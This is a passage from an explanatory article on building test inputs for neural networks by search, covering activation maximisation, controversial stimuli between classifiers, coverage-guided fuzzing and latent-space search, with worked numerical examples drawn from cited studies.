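# Optimising test inputs for neural networks and checking that they test what was intended

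## How a search for a test input works

A test input is an image, a passage of text, a scripted conversation or anything else that an experimenter feeds to a neural network to see how it responds. For most tests, someone collects inputs such as photographs or user questions, runs the network on them and counts the errors. Researchers can also build an input by search. They start from random noise, an existing example or a rough draft, and change it step by step until the network gives a response that they chose beforehand, such as a probability of at least 0.75 that a picture contains a horse. At each step, a program tries a change, measures the network's response and uses the measurement to choose what to try next.

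A neural network is a program that turns an input, written as numbers, into an output through a long chain of simple calculations. The network's weights are adjustable numbers that determine what those calculations do. An activation is the value a unit inside the network takes for a given input. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, first computes a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any number, and then uses a fixed formula to turn the logits into probabilities. The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the right answers, and Fleuret's *The Little Book of Deep Learning* defines training as finding the weights that make the loss small. The gradient of a number lists how fast that number changes as each quantity it depends on changes, so it points in the direction of steepest increase. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights, whereas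 a search for a test input adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed.

### Why build an input when one could sample it

Finding a rare behaviour by sampling takes many draws. If the behaviour appears with probability p on each draw, an experimenter needs about 1/p draws to see it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets for language models usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. If a behaviour has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1 per cent chance of showing it, while a billion queries would show it about 10,000 times.

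To get exact data for *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, so that even a 1-in-100,000 behaviour would appear about 500 times. This was feasible because the model was small, the responses were at most 50 tokens (word fragments) long, and a simple text pattern could detect each behaviour, such as a profane word or a Chinese character. Most people could not do the same with a large model, or with a behaviour that only a human judge can recognise.

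Building an example takes less effort, but it answers a narrower question. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability. An input constructed to trigger a behaviour is evidence that the behaviour is possible, but not of how often ordinary users would meet it. Jones and colleagues estimate frequency separately by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour and extrapolating from the highest values. Constructed examples may also be atypical. Xun and colleagues tried several low-effort ways of making a model show a rare behaviour more often, such as adding an instruction to the prompt, and the resulting responses differed markedly from those the model gives when the behaviour arises by itself.

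Ordinary data can also be useless for telling two networks apart, because accurate classifiers match the same labels and so agree on most ordinary test images. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that sorts pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, and professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network that responded only to traces of the camera could score very well, and more photographs from the same sources would do little to reveal the problem. Golan and colleagues therefore built images on which two networks disagree, so at least one must be wrong. One such image is a pattern that one classifier of handwritten digits labels 7 and another labels 3.

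Other researchers want to know what a single unit inside a network responds to. They can look up the photographs that activate it most, but *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that a photograph of a bird on a branch leaves it unclear whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. A program can instead start from noise and change the image to raise the unit's activation, so that a branch appears only if it raises the activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the advantage of this method as separating what causes the behaviour from what merely accompanies it.

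Software testers were building inputs this way decades before anyone tried it on neural networks. Cohen, in *The Maturation of Search-Based Software Testing*, traces the field to work by Miller and Spooner in 1976, which aimed to find inputs that drive a program down a chosen path. McMinn's *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (2004) shows why guessing does not solve this problem. In a program that classifies triangles, three random whole-number sides between 1 and 100 have a 1 in 10,000 chance of all being equal. Korel's 1990 version of the method replaces a condition such as a = b with the distance between a and b, which shrinks as the inputs get closer to meeting the condition. A program then searches for inputs that reduce this distance. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), applied a similar idea to a unit in a neural network.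 They began with random pixels and followed the gradient of the unit's activation to increase it, a technique they named activation maximisation.

### The loop

The experimenter first chooses a target property, and the search looks for an input that gives the network that property. The search starts from a seed input, which can be an example, a noise pattern or a draft.

A program then proposes a change to the seed. For an image, it can compute the change from the gradient, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. Words have no such small steps between them, so for text the program usually has to try substitutions. Purely random changes work badly in a large input space. In the lecture *Optimizing inputs*, Fleuret followed the gradient for a few steps and got a network to relabel a photograph of a dog as a sundial, with a change of about 1 per cent that people can hardly see. Fleuret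 then tried 1,000 random changes at least as large, and none of them altered the label.

To choose between changes, the program needs an objective, a number that it raises or lowers and that stands in for the target property. The property itself can't serve as the objective because it doesn't show which of two failing inputs is closer. For example, "a probability of at least 0.75" is false at both 0.30 and 0.60. Training has the same difficulty. Fleuret's textbook explains that classifiers learn by minimising a smooth loss because the error rate, which is what people care about, has no useful gradient. However, an input can score well on the objective without having the target property. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for a network's "hartebeest" unit is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike, and nothing guarantees that the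 hartebeest unit ends up more active. If the target property is "hartebeest is the network's top answer", the objective can reach its maximum while the property stays false.

A stopping rule ends the search when the target property reaches a threshold, the objective plateaus or the search budget (the number of steps, model calls or hours the search may use) runs out. The finished input must then pass an acceptance test before anyone uses it in an experiment.

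Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, give the search loop as an algorithm for image classifiers. Each input value has a lower and an upper bound, and the property under test is that the predicted class stays the same everywhere within the bounds. The program draws a seed from a pool, adds a perturbation, moves any out-of-bounds value to the nearest bound, and runs the network. If the class has changed, the program records the input as a counterexample. It also adds to the pool any input that changed the class or activated units that no earlier input had activated, so that later rounds can start from it. The search stops when the time limit is reached. Zhang and Sui's own contribution is to run many such searches in parallel, which found four times as many violations in the same time as running them one by one.

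### A search with two variables

Suppose that a classifier estimates whether an email is urgent from two numbers: a, the share of its letters that are capitals, and b, the share of its sentences that are small talk. It computes

p = sigmoid(2a − b − 1), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logit is 2a − b − 1, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability, p. As Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes, the sigmoid equals 0.5 at a logit of zero and increases with the logit. Both a and b are shares, so each must be between 0 and 1 in a valid input. The target property is p ≥ 0.75.

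The seed input is (0.2, 0.4). Its logit is 0.4 − 0.4 − 1 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. The objective is the logit, which is convenient because its gradient is the same everywhere. The logit rises by twice any increase in a and falls by the amount of any increase in b, so the gradient is (2, −1). At each step, the program moves the input by 0.1 times the gradient, which adds 0.2 to a, subtracts 0.1 from b and raises the logit by 0.5. It stops once p reaches 0.75 or after ten steps.

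| Step | a | b | Logit | Probability | In the valid range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.27 | yes |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.38 | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.50 | yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | yes |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | yes |
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | no |

At step 5 the program halts and reports success, but no email can have 120 per cent of its letters in capitals or small talk in minus 10 per cent of its sentences. The formula can be computed for any two numbers, and 0.82 is its correct value here, but that value doesn't apply to any email that someone could send.

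A smaller step would not have helped, because no valid input reaches 0.75. The logit grows with a and falls with b, so within the valid range it is largest at a = 1 and b = 0, where it equals 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, and reaching 0.75 requires a logit of at least ln 3, about 1.10. Step 4 had already found the best valid input.

An acceptance test on the range would reject the step-5 input at the end. The program could also enforce the range at each step, as Zhang and Sui's does. From step 4 it would propose (1.2, −0.1), then move both values to the nearest permitted ones, which gives (1.0, 0.0) again. It would repeat this until the ten steps ran out, then correctly report that the search had failed, with the probability at 0.73. The experimenter would also keep the best valid input.

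A failed search rarely comes with a proof, as this one does, that no solution exists. The logit in the example can be maximised by inspection, but a deep network's objective can have many separate peaks, and a search that only moves uphill stops at whichever peak it reaches. McMinn describes a small program in which the target requires a = b, b = c and c < 0. A search that starts from (10, 10, 10) and changes one variable at a time makes no progress, because any change to c breaks its equality with b. From the outside, this failure looks the same as the failed email search, although here a solution exists, such as (−1, −1, −1).

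### Three separate questions about the result

To check whether the search reached its target, an experimenter runs the network on the finished input and measures the target property directly, regardless of how the objective changed during the search. Here the search had reached the target at step 5, with 0.82 against a threshold of 0.75, but not at step 4.

An input is valid if it belongs to the domain for which people built the network and still has the label or meaning that the experimenter assigned to it. The step-5 input fails at once. The step-4 input passes the range check, but that is not enough to make it valid. Fleuret's lecture gives the example of a simple statistical model of human height, which assigns a higher probability of being a man to a person three metres tall than to a person two metres tall. A search for the most clearly male height would therefore move towards heights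 that no man has. An email entirely in capitals with no small talk can exist, but a person would have to read it to judge whether it is urgent. People are too slow to consult at every step. One of Golan and colleagues' searches took 373 steps, so they did not use human judgement during the search and instead had 30 people rate 720 finished images afterwards.

How strictly a search should be limited to possible inputs depends on its purpose. Erhan and colleagues let pixel values leave the range of their training images because enforcing that range gave worse results. They wanted a picture of what a unit responds to, which need not be a possible photograph. For someone testing an email classifier, an impossible email is a mistake.

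Suppose the experimenter lowers the target to 0.70, so that (1.0, 0.0) now reaches it and lies in the valid range. The experimenter writes several emails of this kind and gives them to a second program, an assistant that drafts replies, to learn whether it answers urgent messages more briefly. The replies are shorter. Urgency may be the reason, or the assistant may write short replies to anything in capitals, because capitals often go with anger or spam. The classifier's 0.73 doesn't show which explanation is right, since the search worked on the classifier and the experiment is about the assistant. The experimenter needs a manipulation check, a separate measurement showing whether the condition produced the state or change it was meant to produce. One could ask the assistant to rank the emails by how soon they need an answer, and include one that is all in capitals and has no deadline. If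 that email ranks as high as the others, the experiment has measured the effect of capital letters.

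## Building images by following a network's gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers, so a program can search for images in the same way that it searched for the urgent email, only with far more variables. CaffeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, takes pictures of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 154,587 numbers. Nguyen and colleagues write the basic step of activation maximisation as

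new image = old image + ε × ∂a/∂x

Here a is the activation of the chosen unit, x is the image, and the gradient ∂a/∂x has one number for each colour value in the image. The experimenter chooses the step size ε by trial and error, and the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers also call the method feature visualisation when they use it to produce a picture of what a unit responds to.

The activation can belong to one unit at one place in the image, to a channel (the same unit repeated at every place) or to an output class. For a class, a program can raise either the logit or the probability, as Olah and colleagues (2017) describe in *Feature Visualization*. Class probabilities usually add up to 1, so the program can raise one by lowering the logits of the other classes, without adding anything to the picture that belongs to the target class. In their experience, raising the logit gave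 better-looking pictures, though they were unsure why. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the probability when the image should activate the target unit more than any other, because raising the logit of a class such as "hartebeest" does not alone ensure this.

### Why the first results look like noise

Without other constraints, this search usually produces a picture that nobody can recognise. Nguyen and colleagues started from noise and raised CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but people see only a fine-grained pattern.

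The noise comes partly from the number of variables. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the space of images is so large that far too many inputs produce a high activation, and hardly any of them resemble photographs. The program also changes each pixel separately, so nothing makes neighbouring pixels change together as they would across the surface of a real object. Olah and colleagues attribute some of the noise to the design of the networks, though they add that nobody fully understands the cause. Some layers move across the image in jumps of more than one pixel or merge neighbouring values, which leaves a chequerboard pattern in the gradient. A longer run brings out some of what the unit detects in real images, but the noise still dominates.

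### What smoothness terms and range limits change

To get a readable picture, most researchers subtract a penalty R(x) from the objective, so that the program maximises a(x) − R(x). *Human-aligned Deep Learning* gives the usual justification, which is that neighbouring pixels in photographs mostly have similar values and few pixels are extremely bright or dark. A common penalty is the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. For a row of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8. For the row 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, which has one sharp edge, it is 0.6, and for a uniform row it is 0. Total variation therefore penalises speckle most, but it also penalises every edge. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) criticises smoothing penalties for suppressing real detail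 in this way.

Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. A program can also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after small movements. Another method smooths the gradient instead of the image. According to Olah and colleagues, this changes which peak of the objective the search climbs without moving the peaks themselves, and fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently favours it.

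Limits on pixel values ensure that a screen can display the image. Without them, a program can raise an activation by making a pixel brighter than any screen can show, much as the earlier search reached an email with 120 per cent capitals. The program can either move such values back to the limit or prevent them from the start. In one experiment, Golan and colleagues prevented them by storing each pixel as an unrestricted number and passing it through a sigmoid, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. Many of the resulting images still looked meaningless to people.

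Even with a smoothness penalty, an image optimised for "bell pepper" tends to show several pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, or that adding another patch of skin may be easier for the search than assembling a whole pepper. The image alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

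One image can also give too narrow an idea of what a unit detects. Olah and colleagues generated an image suggesting that one unit detected the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. They then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that made the images differ from one another, and some of these had no eyes. Fur texture seemed a better description. The unit also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

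Researchers still use total variation and gradient smoothing. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies them to a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. The paper targets latent features, which are directions in a layer's activations that each respond to one pattern or concept. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, finds these directions. For comparison, the paper also uses the same method to make a picture for a single raw channel of that layer.

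### Whether the pictures show what a unit does

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, argue that such a picture can have nothing to do with how a unit responds to ordinary images. They first built networks in which this is true by design. They added a small circuit to an image classifier that had one unit for feathers and another for doughnuts. The circuit contained a second classifier, which was 99.49 per cent accurate at telling photographs from the artificial pictures that arise during activation maximisation. The circuit passed on the feather unit's activation for a photograph and the doughnut unit's activation for an artificial picture. Visualising the circuit's output therefore produces a doughnut, although the output responds to feathers in photographs. Adding such a circuit to every output unit reduced the network's accuracy on photographs only from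 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Geirhos and colleagues also made a version that needed no second classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more than photographs do, so they added units that stay at zero unless the activation is higher than photographs produce. Optimising an image for any of the 512 units in one layer then produced almost the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

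Most networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified one. For each class, they built a picture to activate the output unit, then compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the class. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The built pictures scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. So a picture built for "cat" activates the cat output largely through different units than photographs of cats do.

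The remaining argument from Geirhos and colleagues is mathematical. Activation maximisation searches for the input at which a function is highest, which reveals little about the function elsewhere. Suppose that two units both have an activation of 0 for a black image and 1 for a white one. The first jumps to nearly 1 as soon as the image is dark grey, and the second stays near 0 until the image is almost white. Both give the same visualisation, but for a mid-grey image the first unit's activation is near 1 and the second's is near 0. Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this for neural networks. For any rule that predicts a unit's activations from its highest and lowest points, there is a network with the same two points for which the rule does no better than always guessing the value halfway between the highest and lowest activations.

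The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that trained networks usually resemble the worst case. The layer-by-layer comparison is more relevant to everyday use, although it covered only the output units of one network and one way of making the pictures. Olah and colleagues had already conceded that feature visualisation alone would never give a full understanding, and they checked their idea about the fur unit against photographs. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using the pictures to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. But they reject the method for outside audits, because a company could build its network to produce misleading pictures.

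The criticism matters less to someone who only needs a test input, because the optimised image does activate the unit, which anyone can confirm by running the network. But it would be a mistake to infer from that image how the unit responds to ordinary ones.

### Making two networks contradict each other

Golan and colleagues use the same kind of search with an objective that involves two networks. Suppose that network A should detect a 7 in an image, and network B a 3. The score of the image is

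min{ pA(7), 1 − pA(3), pB(3), 1 − pB(7) }

where pA(7) is the probability that the image contains a 7 according to A, and so on. The first term is high when A detects a 7, and the second when A does not detect a 3. The third is high when B detects a 3, and the fourth when B does not detect a 7. Since the score is the smallest of the four, it is high only if all of them are. Golan and colleagues call an image that scores at least 0.75 a controversial stimulus.

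An image with pA(7) = 0.9, pA(3) = 0.1, pB(3) = 0.8 and pB(7) = 0.3 has terms of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so its score is 0.7 and it fails. Network B detects the 3 but also responds too strongly to the 7. For the image to pass, pB(7) would have to fall to 0.25.

In many classifiers the probabilities add up to 1, so a high probability for 7 forces a low one for 3, and the score would need only pA(7) and pB(3). But people may see two digits in an image, or none, so Golan and colleagues gave each digit its own sigmoid, which lets a network detect both. If the score used only pA(7) and pB(3), the example would score 0.8 and pass.

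The other two terms make the disagreement a contradiction. In an image that passes, A detects a 7 and no 3, while B detects a 3 and no 7. At least one network must be wrong, whatever the image shows. B is wrong if it shows only a 7, A is wrong if it shows only a 3, and both are wrong if it shows both digits or neither. The program can therefore search for such images without knowing the true label.

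An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network mislabel it, so whether an input counts as one depends on its true label. Experimenters usually keep the alteration small enough to assume that the label stays the same. A larger alteration might turn a 3 into a real 7, and the network's new answer would then be correct. Golan and colleagues did not have to assume a label when making their images. They needed people only afterwards, to decide which network was wrong.

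A plain minimum is awkward to maximise by following gradients, because its gradient depends only on the lowest term. The program therefore converts each term to a logit, l, and maximises a smooth substitute, −log Σ exp(−α × l), in which every term counts but low ones count more. In the example, with α = 1, the lowest term has 48 per cent of the weight in the gradient, the next has 28 per cent, and the other two have 12 per cent each. With α = 10, the lowest has over 99 per cent. Golan and colleagues ran each search at α = 1 until it stopped improving, then continued it at 10 and at 100.

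### The digit experiment

Golan and colleagues compared nine models that recognise handwritten digits, giving 36 pairs. For each pair they attempted 90 images, one for each combination of different target digits for the two models. Each search started from random noise. If the score ended below 0.85, the program tried again from new noise, up to five attempts in all. One model had no exact gradient, so the program estimated gradients for all nine by raising and lowering pixel values and measuring the change.

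From each pair's images they selected the 20 with the highest total score, on the condition that each digit was a target exactly twice for each model. They mixed these 720 images with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Thirty people then rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The measure of a model is the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over the 30 people. Six of the nine models show the pattern:

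| Model | Errors on ordinary digits | Correlation, all images | Controversial images only | Ordinary images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by Synthesis | 1.00% | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Capsule Network with reconstruction | 0.29% | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Gaussian density model | 3.21% | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Adversarially trained network (ℓ2) | 1.07% | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Capsule Network | 0.24% | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
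| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |

Analysis by Synthesis predicted people's ratings best. It is a generative model that has a separate model of how each digit looks and classifies an image by how well each of these fits it. The Gaussian density model is a simpler generative model, while the Capsule Network with reconstruction redraws the image as each digit and compares the results. The other three are discriminative models, which learn only to map images to labels. One of them, the plain Capsule Network, made the fewest errors on ordinary digits but did much worse than Analysis by Synthesis on controversial ones. None of the nine predicted a person's ratings as well as the average rating of the other people did.

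When both models in a pair were discriminative, the images mostly looked meaningless, so people's ratings counted against both. Training one such network on many non-digits as well did not fix this. When a discriminative model faced a generative one, the image was almost always recognisable as the digit that the generative model had to detect.

But on the 100 ordinary digits, the discriminative models predicted people's responses better than either generative model did. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many images of each kind the test includes. In the published version of the paper, Golan and colleagues treat the two kinds of image as tests of different ways a model can resemble people.

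A second experiment used seven models that sort small colour photographs into ten categories. Two groups of 30 people each rated 420 controversial and 60 ordinary images. A hybrid model, which had learned both to label images and to model how they look, had the highest correlation with people's ratings, at 0.434. The Gaussian density model, which had done well on digits, had the lowest, at 0.114. On the controversial images alone, the hybrid was not significantly better than the two adversarially trained networks, so this experiment supports generative models less clearly than the first.

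### When the search finds no such image

Some of the searches never reached 0.75, which left gaps in the set. No controversial image exists if two models assign exactly the same images to both digits, but a search can also fail because the program stops at a local maximum with a low score. Golan and colleagues found that standard gradient ascent with exact gradients got stuck on digit models more often than their slower method, which at first estimated the gradient from large changes in pixel values. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the models agree. In the example that scored 0.7, just below the threshold, one network detects a 7 and the other a 3.

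The starting image also affects how easy it is to recognise a failed search. Some networks have gradients that give a search no useful direction. If the search starts from a real digit, its failure can be mistaken for robustness. Starting from noise makes the problem visible because the search never reaches a confident detection. Golan and colleagues also recommend noise because a real digit can leave visible traces in the final image that come from neither model. When they started from real digits, the Analysis by Synthesis model's classifications still matched people's judgments best.

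### Looking for disagreement in existing photographs

Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Let's disagree to agree*, searched for disagreement in existing photographs instead of building images. They ran 1,355 vision models on two collections and scored each photograph by the share of pairs of models that gave it the same label, which also requires no true labels. If ten models split evenly between "cat" and "horse", 20 of the 45 pairs agree and the score is 0.44. If nine choose "cat" and one chooses "horse", the score is 0.80.

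Cheung and colleagues then took the 1,000 photographs with the lowest scores in each collection. Models at every level of accuracy agreed less on these than on the whole collection, even though accurate models must agree wherever they are right. They prefer photographs because researchers who compare models with biological vision mainly want to know how models respond to natural images. Golan and colleagues expect revealing errors on such images to become rarer as models improve, and argue that a model with the wrong mechanism can still do well on images like those it learned from. Searching through photographs avoids unrecognisable images, but it can only find disagreements about images in the collection. Cheung and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their photographs show where models differ but not which model is closer to people.

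### Changing a scene instead of its pixels

A search can also avoid pixel noise by changing the objects in a scene and computing the pixels from them. A renderer is a program that turns a description of shapes, materials, lights and a camera into a picture. A differentiable renderer also computes how each pixel would change with each part of the description. The gradient then runs from the network's activations through the pixels to parts of the description, such as the position of a point on an object's surface. An experimenter can let only the shape vary, so any change in the activations comes from shape, not lighting or material.

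*MRD* (Beilharz and Wallis, 2025) used such a renderer to look for scenes that produce nearly the same activations as a target scene (such inputs are called model metamers). To recover the shape of a dragon, the search started from a sphere with 16,000 corner points and used 25 camera positions. At each step, the program rendered the object from one position, compared the network's activations with those for the target, and moved the points to reduce the difference. For materials, it adjusted properties such as roughness and reset any value outside its physical range to the nearest limit. The search became unstable without these limits.

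For comparison, Beilharz and Wallis ran the same search to match the target's pixels. They counted a network-guided search as successful if its activations came at least as close to the target's as those from the pixel-matching search. In their results tables, 20 of 24 searches for a material succeeded, but only 15 of 72 searches for a shape did. They suggest that materials are easier because they have fewer properties, and adjusting these changes the picture smoothly, whereas moving part of a surface can suddenly hide or reveal what is behind it.

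One failed search for the dragon, using the widely used image classifier ResNet-50, reached a similarity of 0.972, close to the 0.994 of the reference run, but produced a spiky blob that looked nothing like a dragon. Beilharz and Wallis take this as a sign that very different shapes can produce similar activations in ResNet-50. A physically possible object can therefore be as unrecognisable as pixel noise. They also point to weaknesses in the test. The networks were trained on photographs rather than renderings, and some camera positions showed the object from below, an angle that is rare in photographs. The visible background may also have given the search strong clues to the object's outline.

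## Mutating inputs and searching the space of a generative model

A program that follows a gradient needs access to the inside of the network, and it changes every pixel in whatever way raises the objective. A program without that access can try a change, run the network on the result and keep the change if it raises the objective. This takes more runs, but the experimenter decides which changes the program may try. The experimenter can allow only changes that weather or a camera could cause, such as fog or blur, or only images that can be generated by a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in its training data.

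### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing is an old method of software testing in which a program feeds altered inputs to the software and watches for failures. Zhang and Sui's search loop is an example of coverage-guided fuzzing, in which the program also measures how much of the network's internal behaviour the inputs have exercised so far. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, use a version for image classifiers that works like this:

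1. The program puts every test image that the network classifies correctly into a queue. These are the seed inputs.
2. It picks a seed from the queue.
3. It alters the seed, for example by changing the brightness or contrast, adding fog or rain, or blurring the image.
4. It runs the network on the altered image and computes the coverage.
5. If the network's label is now wrong, the program records a failure and takes the image out of the queue. If the label is still right and coverage has risen, the image joins the queue as a new seed. Otherwise the program discards it.
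6. It returns to step 2, and stops after 15,000 rounds or when the queue is empty.

The goal is to find images that the network mislabels, but the search optimises for coverage. Coverage is a loose proxy for mislabelling, because an image that activates a new unit is not necessarily any closer to being mislabelled.

A wrong label counts as a failure only if the alteration has left the true label unchanged. In one of Vekariya and colleagues' examples, a house number 6 is still plainly a 6 after a contrast adjustment, but the network labels it 5. Earlier fuzzing tools often discarded images whose pixels had changed too much. Vekariya and colleagues dropped this limit because fog and motion blur change nearly every pixel. Without it, nothing in the fuzzing loop stops the fog from hiding the digit.

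Compared with changing raw pixels freely, this kind of mutation finds failures that are easier to interpret, such as a traffic sign that the network misreads in rain. But every result is a variant of an existing picture, so adding fog or blur can't show the sign from behind or put a second sign next to it.

### Four measures of coverage

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, whose activations both lay between 0 and 8 on the training images. A seed image gives A an activation of 1 and B an activation of 5. The program makes a foggy copy of the seed, which raises A to 3, and a blurred copy, which raises B to 9.

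Neuron coverage is the share of units whose activation has exceeded a threshold for at least one test image. With a threshold of 4, the seed covers unit B but not unit A, and neither copy covers A.

To measure k-multisection coverage, the program divides each unit's training range into k equal sections and calculates the share of sections that the test images reach. With k = 4, the two units have eight sections. The seed reaches one section of each unit, and the foggy copy reaches a second section of A. Boundary coverage instead uses the regions below and above each unit's training range. There are four such regions here, and only the blurred copy reaches one.

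Surprise coverage depends on how unusual an image's activations are compared with those of the training images. One version takes the distance from the test image to the nearest training image of the class that the network predicts, and divides it by the distance from that training image to the nearest one of any other class. Suppose that these two training images have activations of (1, 4) and (6, 4), which are 5 apart. The seed, at (1, 5), is 1 away from the first, so its surprise is 1/5 = 0.20. To turn such scores into coverage, the program divides their range into equal buckets and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one image. The table uses five buckets between 0 and 1.

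| Image | A | B | Neuron coverage so far | 4-section coverage so far | Boundary coverage so far | Surprise | Surprise coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 5 | 1/2 | 2/8 | 0/4 | 0.20 | 1/5 |
| Foggy copy | 3 | 5 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 0/4 | 0.45 | 2/5 |
| Blurred copy | 1 | 9 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 3/5 |

If the network still labels both copies correctly, a program guided by neuron coverage discards both. With 4-section coverage it keeps the foggy copy, and with boundary coverage it keeps the blurred one. Vekariya and colleagues' program keeps any image that scores higher for surprise than the image it came from, so it would keep both.

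They also test two other versions of surprise, one based on how densely the training images surround the test image and one on the mean and spread of each class. Their last criterion, latent space class dispersion, is the average distance of the test images from the centre of their class. It needs little memory because the program stores only one centre per class. It also uses the activations of a single layer, while neuron coverage and related criteria need those of every unit.

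### Comparing 84 fuzzing set-ups

Vekariya and colleagues combined seven coverage criteria with three ways of choosing seeds and ran each combination on four image datasets, for a total of 84 configurations. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes).

Two of the seed-selection methods come from earlier tools, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter. TensorFuzz picks at random from the five newest images in the queue and one image from anywhere in it, so most picks are recent descendants of a few seeds. DeepHunter lowers the chance of choosing an image each time it alters that image, but it counts each descendant separately, so one original photograph with many descendants can still take up much of the search. Vekariya and colleagues' own method, Equalized Sampling, counts alterations per original photograph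 and skips a photograph after about 100. Zhang and Sui's batch fuzzer uses a fourth method, which gives more weight to seeds that raised coverage or caused a violation.

On average, Equalized Sampling found failures from 77.58 per cent of the available seeds, DeepHunter's method from 64.61 per cent and TensorFuzz's from 6.99 per cent. Its advantage over DeepHunter was large on traffic signs (83.10 against 65.00 per cent) but small on house numbers (48.82 against 48.10 per cent). Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many house-number seeds never trigger new coverage. The budget may also be part of the explanation, because if each round uses one seed, 15,000 rounds can reach at most 62 per cent of the 24,166 house-number seeds.

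Run time depended heavily on the criterion. A run of 15,000 rounds took 128 minutes on average with class dispersion, about 18.6 hours with neuron coverage and 52.5 hours with k-multisection coverage, for which the program tracked 1,500 sections per unit. On CIFAR-100, the most demanding case, k-multisection coverage took six and a half days and class dispersion about two hours.

The extra time added little coverage. On CIFAR-100, the original test images reached 61.94 per cent of the sections. The failures found by optimising k-multisection coverage directly reached 75.83 per cent, less than the 79.83 per cent reached by those found with class dispersion. All 84 configurations used some criterion, so the study can't show how much coverage an unguided search with the same fog and blur would have achieved. Failures can also cover less than ordinary images do. On house numbers, the test images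 filled 68.6 per cent of the buckets for density-based surprise, and the failures filled between 49.9 and 56.6 per cent.

Vekariya and colleagues then retrained each network on the failures found with one criterion and tested it on failures found with others. Average accuracy on these failures rose from 2.82 to 80.36 per cent. The starting figure is low because the set included only images that the network had misclassified. The same kinds of fog and blur produced both the training and the test failures, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of image change.

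On the original test images, accuracy fell by 0.37 percentage points on average, and by two to three points on traffic signs. These figures may understate the loss of accuracy on unseen images, because the seeds were test images and so the retrained networks had trained on altered copies of many of them.

The choice of seeds affected retraining more than the choice of criterion did. Failures found with TensorFuzz's method came from few original images, and retraining on them lowered accuracy on the original test images by 21.05 points on average and by 42.77 points on CIFAR-100. Retraining on failures found with Equalized Sampling raised accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 images by 3.42 points.

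### Evolving a code instead of an image

A generative model allows larger changes than fog or blur, and these can alter an object's shape while the result still looks like a real picture. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo's extended version of their 2020 workshop paper, presents one such method, SINVAD. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. For handwritten digits, each image has 784 pixels and each code has 400 numbers. Most codes near a real digit's code decode to something like a digit, whereas most lists of pixel values look nothing like one.

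The search encodes a seed image, changes the code, decodes the result and scores the decoded image with the network under test. In its simplest form, the program adds a random amount to one number in the code and keeps the change if the score improves. To find an image that the network labels differently from the seed, Kang and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which works on a group of codes at once. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

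- infinite, if the network still gives the seed's label
- the distance between the candidate's code and the seed's code, if the label has changed.

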